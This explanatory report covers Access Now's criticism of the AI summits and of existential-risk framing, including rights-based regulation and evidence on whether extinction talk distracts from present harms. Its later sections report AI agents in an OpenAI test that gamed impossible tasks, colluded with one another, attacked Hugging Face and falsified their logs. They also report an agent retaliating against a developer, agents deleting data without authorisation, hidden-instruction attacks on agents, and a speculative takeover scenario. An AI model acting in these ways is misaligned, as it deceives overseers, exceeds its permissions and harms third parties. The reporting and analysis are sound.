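# Access Now's critique of the AI safety summits and of existential-risk framing

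## What is Access Now, and what were the AI summits?

Access Now is an international organisation that campaigns for human rights in the use of digital technology. It criticises the AI summits, the meetings on artificial intelligence that governments held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Access Now argues that the summits gave too little room to human rights and to civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and community groups. It also argues that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful fraud accusations, discrimination and mass surveillance.

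### The organisation

Access Now says it began during the 2009 Iranian election as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online while their government blocked and censored the internet. It now has more than 130 staff on five continents and is funded by foundations, development agencies, companies and individuals. Much of its work has little to do with AI. Its helpline gives activists, journalists and human rights defenders digital security advice around the clock in nine languages, and has handled more than 10,000 cases since 2013. Its grants programme had paid out $6.1 million to 124 recipients by the end of 2021. It also runs a long-standing campaign against internet shutdowns. Access Now came to AI after years of watching states and companies use technology against people, which probably explains much of how it sees the subject.

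Access Now also runs RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology that started in Silicon Valley in 2011 and drew 9,329 registered participants in 2022. The 2026 conference was due to open in Lusaka on 5 May, but Zambia's government halted it when delegates were already on their way. *Censored in Lusaka* (Heard, 2026) reported that Zambia cited a need for "comprehensive disclosure of critical information", while Access Now pointed to Chinese interference. The organisers had expected more than 5,000 people, and announced a 24-hour online summit as the first of several smaller events (RightsCon, 2026).

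Access Now's first big statement on AI was the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, which it wrote with Amnesty International and launched at RightsCon in Toronto on 16 May 2018. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). Many companies and institutes were then publishing ethical principles for AI, all of them voluntary. Access Now and Amnesty International believed that international human rights law already provided binding rules, and that the task was to apply them to machine learning.

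### Rights or risks

Access Now applied that view to European Union lawmaking in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in February 2021, two months before the European Commission proposed its AI Act. A rights-based approach starts from what international human rights law forbids and requires, and does not weigh rights against benefits. A risk-based approach sorts AI systems by how much harm they might do and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. The Commission had suggested that a system should generally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health, and its particular use were risky.

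Access Now objected that a dangerous system wrongly classed as low-risk would escape proper oversight, and that companies assessing risks to other people's rights would have a commercial interest in finding those risks small. It also argued that trying to lower the risk was a mistake for some uses, because no safeguard could make them acceptable. It wanted those uses banned outright, including remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) and software that guesses a person's gender. For everything else, it wanted a compulsory human rights impact assessment in every sector, public and private, with the burden of proof on whoever wished to build or use the system.

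Its model was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, which gives people rights over their data even when the risk in a given case is small. Daniel Leufer of Access Now and Fanny Hidvegi, who formerly led its AI work, later compared the two approaches at length in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the AI Act's departure from this model undermines the Act's protection of human rights. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, also dispute the common belief that Europe's AI rules are fundamentally rights-driven, but on different grounds. They attribute the rules to Europe's particular culture, politics and history, and warn other countries against assuming that they should follow Europe's example.

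The rights-based and risk-based approaches overlap more than the slogan "rights, not risks" implies. Access Now allowed that some form of risk assessment could follow the human rights assessment. The Toronto Declaration has a rule against opaque systems "in high-risk contexts", which requires someone to decide which contexts are high-risk. Human rights law also lets states limit many rights, including privacy, when the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and judging proportionality involves a kind of weighing. The approaches still differ in where they start and in who has to prove what.

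### A worked example

Suppose a tax authority buys a system that scores child-benefit claims for likely fraud. The contractor trained it on past investigations, in which officials had scrutinized parents of foreign nationality most closely. The system gives a high score to a family that has done nothing wrong. An official who cannot see why stops the payments and demands that the family repay two years of benefits.

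The Toronto Declaration centres on the right to equality and non-discrimination. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, prohibits discrimination "in law or in fact" in any field that public authorities regulate. The discrimination need not be intentional, since the international definition covers distinctions with a discriminatory "purpose or effect". The family's rights to social security, data protection and due process are also at stake. A wrong score alone might breach none of these rights if an official checked it and cleared the family the next day. The problems are what drove the score and the authority's decision to cut off the money without giving reasons or a hearing.

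The state keeps the primary duty even when it hires a contractor. Under the Declaration, the authority should have examined the system for discrimination before buying it and throughout its use. It should also have told the public it was using such a system, and avoided one whose decisions nobody could explain. The contractor has a separate responsibility to look for discriminatory results, prevent them and publish what it finds. If it cannot reduce the risk of discrimination enough, it should not use the system for this purpose.

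To get a remedy, the family first has to learn that a machine was involved, which people in this position often do not know. It must then be able to appeal and, if necessary, go to court. If it wins, reparation can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that this will not happen again.

A regulator working by degrees of risk would come at the same system from the other end. It would class benefit scoring as high-risk and make the authority test the system, document it and bring down the errors. If the system then wrongly flagged one family in a thousand where it had flagged one in fifty, the regulation would have worked, though not for that one family. (A risk-based law can of course add a right to complain, and then the gap narrows.)

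On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Amnesty International UK cited its 2021 research on a discriminatory system that the Dutch tax authorities had used to look for fraud in child-benefit claims. It said the people affected were still waiting for justice, and that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly put disabled people through fraud investigations. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promoted AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud.

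### The campaign over the EU AI Act

The Commission kept the risk-based structure that Access Now had argued against, so Access Now tried to improve the bill within that structure. In November 2021, it and more than 110 other organisations published a joint list of demands. In May 2022, the coalition turned these into draft amendments, which Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal* lists with their drafters. Access Now led or shared the drafting of proposed bans on emotion recognition, discriminatory biometric categorisation, and remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. It also led an amendment that would have let the EU update all the Act's risk categories as technology changed. Fair Trials and EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, drafted the coalition's proposed ban on predictive policing.

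The first summit, at Bletchley, took place near the end of Access Now's campaign of almost three years over the EU AI Act. EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act five weeks later, on 8 December 2023. When the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) called it "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation", full of exceptions won by industry and police lobbying. Access Now's coalition thinks the law has since become weaker. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), to which Access Now contributed, condemns a set of changes that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, another coalition member, also opposed the changes, but its *AI Omnibus* (2026) records that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals.

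### What the first summit was worried about

The British government called the Bletchley meeting with harms on a different scale in mind. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity's survival is at stake. An AI-aided biological attack that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. People on both sides of the debate conflate the two, which causes confusion because the governments mentioned "catastrophic" and "severe" harm in their summit declarations but never extinction.

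Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and for some narrower systems that could do similar harm.

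By 2023 many AI researchers took the larger risks seriously, mostly because progress had surprised them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 four months later. Developers train such models on huge amounts of data without specifying each ability, and they could not reliably predict what the next model would be able to do. A model that explains biology well to a student may also explain it well to someone who wants a weapon. Researchers also worried about control, because developers who do not fully understand their systems might build one that pursues something they never intended and is too capable for them to correct. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories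 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Other researchers thought the fear was far-fetched.

### From safety to impact

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists five objectives, four on the safety of frontier AI and one on showcasing the good that AI could do. Participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, resolving to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and policies to address them. New Zealand joined a year later. A smaller group of governments and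 companies agreed on state-led testing of new models before release. The summit also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its own testing.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. They called it simply the AI Seoul Summit and added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda alongside safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives some credit to the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. According to the texts collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which endorses a "risk-based approach" and has an annexed plan for their safety institutes to cooperate. Twenty-seven countries,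 not including China, and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. The ministers were more specific about their fears than the governments at Bletchley had been, naming models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves without permission.

Sixteen companies initially signed a separate, voluntary agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

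France dropped "safety" from the title of the Paris meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. French officials had told CSIS the year before that safety would be one of five topics. The priorities in the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) are wider access to AI, openness and trust, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. A short paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in cooperation on safety. The published list of signatories contains 57 states (Estonia appears twice), including China and India, as well as international bodies and a few private organisations. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

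India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the first of the series held in the Global South. Its stated purpose was to spread the benefits of AI. The official text of the declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and access to computing resources. It describes its main initiatives as voluntary, and several also as non-binding. Ninety countries endorsed it, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and this time they included the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration does not contain the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", or the phrase "human rights".

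## What has Access Now said about each summit?

Access Now signed a joint letter about the Bletchley AI summit, apparently published nothing about Seoul, wrote its own press release about Paris and ran two events in New Delhi. Its criticism of the attention given to existential risk appears in the joint letter and in a staff member's remarks in New Delhi. The press release does not mention existential risk.

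### Bletchley: a signature on a joint letter

Access Now was among the more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners who sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Other signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla. Three British groups coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online.

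In the letter, which is about 300 words long, the signatories complained that the summit was a closed-door event, that the government had involved civil society selectively, and that the agenda was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". They added that the companies building those systems were also trying to shape the rules. They seem to imply that the choice of guests explains the agenda, since companies may be more comfortable discussing what their future products might do than what their current ones are doing.

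The signatories then listed harms that they said millions of people already felt. They wrote that algorithms were firing workers and that lenders were profiling applicants unfairly by identity or postcode. They also cited authoritarian biometric surveillance and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. They said a handful of big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists and smothering innovation. They named no particular system or victim. Surveillance and predictive policing were familiar targets of Access Now's coalition in Brussels, while the example of algorithms firing workers sounds more like a concern of the unions.

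The letter's signatories wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not explain whether "equal" meant a share of the places, time to speak or a hand in drafting the final declaration, so it is hard to judge whether any later summit met the demand. They also did not request a law, a ban or an impact assessment, and the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the letter. This is odd because Access Now, which signed it, had spent five years arguing that human rights law should be the starting point for governing AI. The coordinators probably needed wording that trade unions, technologists and academics could all accept. The letter is therefore better evidence of what Access Now was willing to sign than of how it reasoned.

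It is also milder about existential risk than it first appears. The signatories called the risk remote and speculative, but they did not call it unreal, and they wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". So they were complaining about proportion, and about which problems to deal with first. (They did not explain how one kind of work would lay the foundations for the other.)

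The coordinators were blunter in their publicity. The press release that Cantwell-Corn published for Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, describes the summit as focused on speculative risks "instead of" current threats, a stronger charge than "overly focused". In the same release, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group criticised an agenda of "future, apocalyptic risks", and Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape AI. Access Now signed the letter, but the remarks in the release are not its own.

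Access Now seems to have published no statement of its own on the Bletchley summit. It discussed existential risk in an explainer that year, but the letter is the best evidence of its view of the summit.

### Seoul: no statement

Access Now appears to have published nothing, alone or with others, about the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. It did take part in a different summit in Seoul, the third Summit for Democracy, which South Korea hosted from 18 to 20 March 2024, and announced events for it (Access Now, 2024). That summit was part of a series on resisting authoritarian government that began in 2021.

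In the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Korean lawyers' association Minbyun and several other organisations urged governments to develop international rules that would protect people's safety and human rights. Access Now did not sign the statement.

It is unclear what Access Now thought of the summit's best-known result, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, the organisation dismissed the AI ethics guidelines of 2018 as "toothless" and recalled its own demand for enforceable law. The same objection applies to the commitments, which companies can drop without penalty. But the companies also promised to hold back models that were too risky, which the 2018 guidelines mostly did not ask of them, and Access Now may or may not have given them credit for that.

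### Paris: a verdict of its own

Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, a press release of 14 February 2025, seems to be the only full verdict on a summit that the organisation has written by itself. Its subtitle calls the Paris meeting "a missed opportunity", the same phrase that the signatories had used about Bletchley, but for nearly the opposite reason. The signatories thought in 2023 that governments were spending too much time on remote dangers, while Access Now thought that governments in Paris had spent too little time on danger of any kind. It wrote that the summit had centred on rapid innovation, with "no meaningful space" for a full view of the AI industry's risks or for safeguards based on human rights law.

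The release opens with Google's recent decision to revise its own ethical guidelines, which had kept its AI out of surveillance and weapons. Access Now saw this as showing the need for global rules and accountability. The release mainly criticizes the political mood around the summit, which Access Now described as dominated by calls for deregulation and for "innovation at all costs". It does not mention existential risk, frontier AI or catastrophic risk. France had already removed "safety" from the summit's title, so there was much less talk of such risks for Access Now to object to.

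The tone is also more diplomatic than in 2023. Access Now acknowledged the French government's leadership in convening the summit. It said the closing statement had the right intentions on human rights, transparency and the environment but was "devoid of tangible action", which it blamed on geopolitics. It welcomed Current AI, a new initiative to fund "public interest AI", hoping that wider public involvement would counter private monopolies over AI development. It asked the fund to support movements that nurture "the digital rights ecosystem" and to prioritise issues affecting marginalised groups. Access Now is part of that ecosystem, so it was not a neutral adviser on how to spend the money, although the request is consistent with its other campaigns.

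Access Now's most specific criticism was that the summit fell below a standard that the world's governments had already accepted by consensus at the United Nations. Over the previous 18 months, Access Now wrote, the General Assembly had adopted several resolutions asserting that human rights and humanitarian law apply to the whole life of an AI system, from design to use. By its account, the resolutions also prohibit any system that can't be run without breaking human rights law or that puts people's rights in too much danger.

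This comparison is clever because it holds governments to their own words. The idea that no safeguard can make some systems acceptable is also one Access Now had pressed on the EU since 2021. Access Now had also tried to influence the Assembly's wording by signing ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a joint statement that urged the drafters of one resolution to build on the work of the UN's human rights experts. But "prohibit" is a strong word for what these resolutions do, because the General Assembly can recommend that states give up a technology but can't make them. If the Paris statement was too weak because it lacked concrete action, the resolutions have much the same weakness.

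Access Now attended the main summit, as did some of its partners, particularly those in the EU. It complained that the organisers had invited only a few civil society organisations, and it was especially concerned about those from the Global Majority, its term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich Western countries. It wrote that the organisers seemed to have given priority to speakers from technology companies, which made the conversation unbalanced. The complaint is a little more credible because Access Now was there itself, but it gave no count of invitations or speakers and did not name anyone who was left out.

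The last complaint was about the environment, which the Bletchley letter had not mentioned. The summit launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI, which Access Now criticised as non-binding and unfunded. Access Now also claimed that AI and its computing costs were "directly responsible" for rapid environmental degradation, but gave no figures. Data centres use a great deal of power, but they are one cause among many, so the claim needed an estimate of their share.

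Access Now promised to keep pressing for human rights and for the people most affected by the industry, and did not propose boycotting later summits. Four days after the release, it also described a better process to the UN, which was then planning a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its proposals were much more concrete than the "equal seat" of 2023. In Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2025), its lawyer Laura O'Brien said that both the panel and the Dialogue should centre on human rights law and the UN's development goals. She said the panel should be independent, with members from many regions, languages and disciplines. It should bring together existing research, prioritise assessments of how AI affects human rights, and leave policy recommendations to others. For the Dialogue, she asked for remote participation, with enough funding and support for everyone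 to take part safely and equally.

### New Delhi: inside and outside the official programme

Access Now organised events at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 but does not seem to have published an assessment of it afterwards. Its list of AI publications has nothing between a blog post on 19 February, while the summit was still running, and an article on humanitarian aid on 26 March.

Access Now (2026) advertised two events, one outside the official summit and one within it. On the evening of 19 February, Access Now, the Indian research group Aapti Institute and the American group AI Now invited people to discuss what was "being left unsaid in official rooms". The speakers were Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the EU AI Act; Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*; and Seema Chishti, who edits the Indian news site The Wire. The next day, Access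 Now held an official summit session with Global Partners Digital, a rights group that works on technology policy.

The organisers built the official session around a standard cybersecurity model, in which a secure system keeps information confidential, protects its integrity and stays available to the people who need it. Access Now had just published a three-part blog series along the same lines. Access Now's executive director, Alejandro Mayoral Baños, opened the session by connecting each property to human rights. He said that a breach of confidentiality threatens privacy, corrupted information distorts democratic debate, and a failure of availability can cut people off from critical services.

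Raman Jit Singh Chima, then Access Now's Asia-Pacific policy director, said that too much of the discussion of AI security had come from "very particular existential risk concerns which are still valid", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026). He recalled the Bletchley summit as preoccupied with whether AI could undermine the protection of nuclear facilities, and joked that the subtext was Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. He said the everyday concern was that AI could undo 15 years of work on making the internet and ordinary devices more secure. Companies would get their weaknesses fixed first, he said, and people who depend on government systems for things like welfare would come last.

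Chima was unfair to Bletchley, where nuclear plants were at most a small part of the agenda. But while the 2023 letter had called existential risks remote and speculative, Chima conceded that the concerns were valid and objected to how much attention they got. He was one employee speaking off the cuff on a panel, so his remarks should not count as a change in policy.

The panel also spent a good deal of time on software that acts in ways its users never intended, a subject that worries AI safety researchers. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, described OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use a person's files and online accounts. A developer had rejected code that OpenClaw submitted to his project, and Tiwari said it responded by writing a blog post attacking the developer and promoting it online. Chima was more cautious, noting that people turned out to be behind some of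 what OpenClaw seemed to do by itself. Even so, he asked whether AI development should "go slower", and he did not want governments to wait for a disaster before acting.

People had discussed keeping a register of AI incidents since the first summit, and cybersecurity specialists already had their own reporting systems. Chima also said that the two kinds of system did not connect, and he wanted Switzerland and the UN to take up the problem after New Delhi.

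### The United Nations and the next summit

Since New Delhi, Access Now has done most of its international work on AI at the UN. The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and companies, researchers and civil society took part alongside governments. In ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time. The 2023 signatories had wanted seats for communities and workers, and a government with a seat may still ignore the people its systems harm.

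Access Now took part both as a member of the Global Digital Rights Coalition and on its own. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which made a written submission in May, wants international rules on technology to be based on human rights law and broad participation. In Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026), delivered on 7 July in a session on human rights, its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena asked for binding legal standards on surveillance technology and AI, and called for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights law and the laws of war. Three weeks earlier, in Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, the organisation had joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other groups and individuals in demanding an end to AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

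Gigena's other points were about power between countries. He wanted the views of the Global Majority to count alongside those of the leading AI powers, and he encouraged these regions and middle-sized powers to pool their resources. He said developers should share models openly enough for poorer countries to build their own expertise, but with "necessary safeguards", which he did not specify. He also said people needed agency over AI as well as access to it. This last point seems to be a reply to the New Delhi summit, which had been largely about spreading access, although Gigena did not mention the summits.

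He did criticise "a handful of companies who are prioritising AI acceleration over all other concerns". The signatories of the 2023 letter had also objected to the power of a handful of companies, and Access Now has continued to distrust the industry and to demand that affected people take part. In 2023 it complained that the companies were helping to steer governments towards speculative dangers, but by 2026 its complaint was that they were moving too fast. Many people who fear existential risk would agree with the newer complaint, though for different reasons.

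Access Now has also pressed its demand for participation in other institutions. In April 2026 it signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, about the slow creation of the forum meant to advise on implementing the EU AI Act. In July it raised AI-related security risks at a UN meeting in New York, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). In September, during the General Assembly's high-level week, it held an event called *From surveillance to governance: recentering human rights in the UN AI agenda*. By then Chima had moved to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), another digital rights organisation. APC (2026) published the keynote he gave in Geneva on its behalf.

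Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit. Chima briefly mentioned the country in New Delhi, but Access Now does not otherwise seem to have commented on the summit yet. Its most recent post on AI, from 21 October 2026, is about openness in AI development as a way to give people more control over the technology.

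## Does talk of existential risk draw attention away from present harms?

Experiments suggest that talk of existential risk does not make ordinary people care less about present harms. Any effect on what governments work on is harder to determine, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Access Now argued in two of its own publications that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or regulation given to present harms. This distraction argument appears in a May 2023 explainer on generative AI and in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, from about autumn 2024.

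### What Access Now argued

In the explainer, Access Now wrote that GPT-4 and Google's Bard were not close to superintelligent, that they worked in the same basic way as a phone's auto-complete, and that there was "no danger of them seizing power and eliminating humanity". It credited Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers with debunking "sci-fi speculation" about existential risk. It wanted people to look instead at software that monitors workers, welfare systems that label innocent people as fraudsters, machine translation that puts refugees at risk, and systems that reinforce discriminatory policing.

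Access Now was harsher in its 2024 article, writing that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" was draining regulators' energy while they ignored surveillance and online abuse. It partly blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation and has funded much work on existential risk from AI. It called the movement's approach "radically utilitarian" and incompatible with human rights, and linked some organisations at the movement's fringes to racist and eugenicist ideas. Access Now also thought the distraction suited companies that wanted to avoid strong regulation, though it did not accuse them of inventing the fear.

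Access Now put the loopholes in new laws first, followed by industry lobbying, and did not treat effective altruism as the main problem. It also complained that the "understandable desire" to share AI's benefits fairly was drawing attention away from harms. Existential risk was therefore one of several subjects competing with present harms for attention, including some that Access Now supported.

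AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions and is listed by Access Now as a partner, made a more careful case in a 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because governments then discuss how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They also object to calculations that let distant catastrophes outweigh everything else.

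### Are the risks only speculative?

Access Now was right in 2023 that GPT-4 was not about to seize power. But that statement was about the systems of the day, while "will never materialize" covers every system anyone might build, and Access Now gave no argument for this much larger claim. The larger claim also fits badly with the open letter Access Now signed before Bletchley, whose signatories wrote that work on present harms would help manage future risks, and so assumed that such risks could arise.

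The letter's milder claim is easier to defend. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way it could work, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with an existential threat. They think longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, may overlook such chains because these are hard to model, but admit the point needs more research. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also looks for ways existing AI systems could worsen other existential dangers.

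A risk can be speculative and still deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more unlikely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That probability is hard to estimate. Müller and Spielkamp rightly point out that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements about something unprecedented, rather than counting outcomes, as with coin flips. The often-quoted median estimate of 5 percent for outcomes as bad as extinction is therefore only an opinion. But "never" is also a forecast, and Access Now offered less support for it than the surveys offer for their estimates.

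### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026 there was better evidence about whether AI systems could act against their developers' wishes. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use software as well as produce text, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research.

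OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to see how well they could exploit flaws in software. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software.

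They soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without completing the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their logs and disqualify them, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about the scorer. Many recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own logs, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of those it examined.

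The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the limits of the inquiry. The logs were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. Still, the central facts are hard to reconcile with the auto-complete comparison. A model that produces its output by prediction can still attack another company if it can run commands.

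Researchers who worry about existential risk have long predicted that AI systems would pursue aims nobody gave them, and would deceive the people or systems checking them if that helped. The attack is evidence for that part of their argument, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not examine whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes. An AI system that threatened humanity would have to survive determined efforts to shut it down, and would probably also have to control weapons or industry.

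Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines agents staying hidden inside an AI company, recruiting newer models and gradually gaining control of the company's work. The figure is a personal impression, and most of the steps she describes have not happened. But she had read the evidence closely, and it now seems unwise to assume that such risks "will never materialize".

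Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, applied the distraction argument to the attack. In AI Now's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that the story of machines going rogue lets OpenAI escape blame for neglecting basic engineering precautions. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its account can't settle whether she is right about them. Her criticism is compatible with worry about the agents, because even if OpenAI is to blame for weak safeguards, people still need to know what the agents do when safeguards fail.

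### Access Now on insecure models

Access Now does not seem to have commented on the attack, but five months earlier it had published *Artificial Insecurity*, a series on the security of large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most agents. The first part, from 5 February 2026, covers leaks of private information. It describes browser extensions that were marketed as protecting people's data but recorded what eight million users typed into chatbots. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in material an agent reads and so trick it into revealing things like credit card details.

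In the second part of *Artificial Insecurity*, Access Now discussed false information. It cited a study that found more than 22 American court cases in two months in which filings referred to cases that did not exist. It still compared language models to "fancy auto-complete programs".

The third part, from 19 February, comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Access Now opened it with HAL, the computer that refuses to let astronauts back into their spacecraft in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wrote that such science fiction was "becoming reality (sort of)". It reported that agents had deleted data and altered complex systems without authorisation. It wanted "hard brakes" to stop agents from making irreversible changes to files, and systems that pause to ask a person before high-stakes decisions.

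Researchers who fear a loss of human control want much the same. Unlike many of them, Access Now prefers to treat language models as a "normal technology" and does not assume they lead to superintelligence. It also complains that research on alignment, which tries to make models behave as intended, rarely draws on human rights expertise. But when an agent ignores its user's wishes and destroys files, that is both a present harm and a small loss of control. Access Now's own examples don't separate the two as clearly as the distraction argument requires.

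### Public attention

The best direct test of displacement is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

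Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also asked how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

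Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

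One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, such readers gave slightly higher ratings instead, but the difference was not significant.

The result is reassuring, but some readers have overstated it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while an editor with one front page has to leave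 something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the findings as evidence about individuals, which leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way but is weaker. After existential risk became prominent in the spring of 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased, and well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so these trends can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

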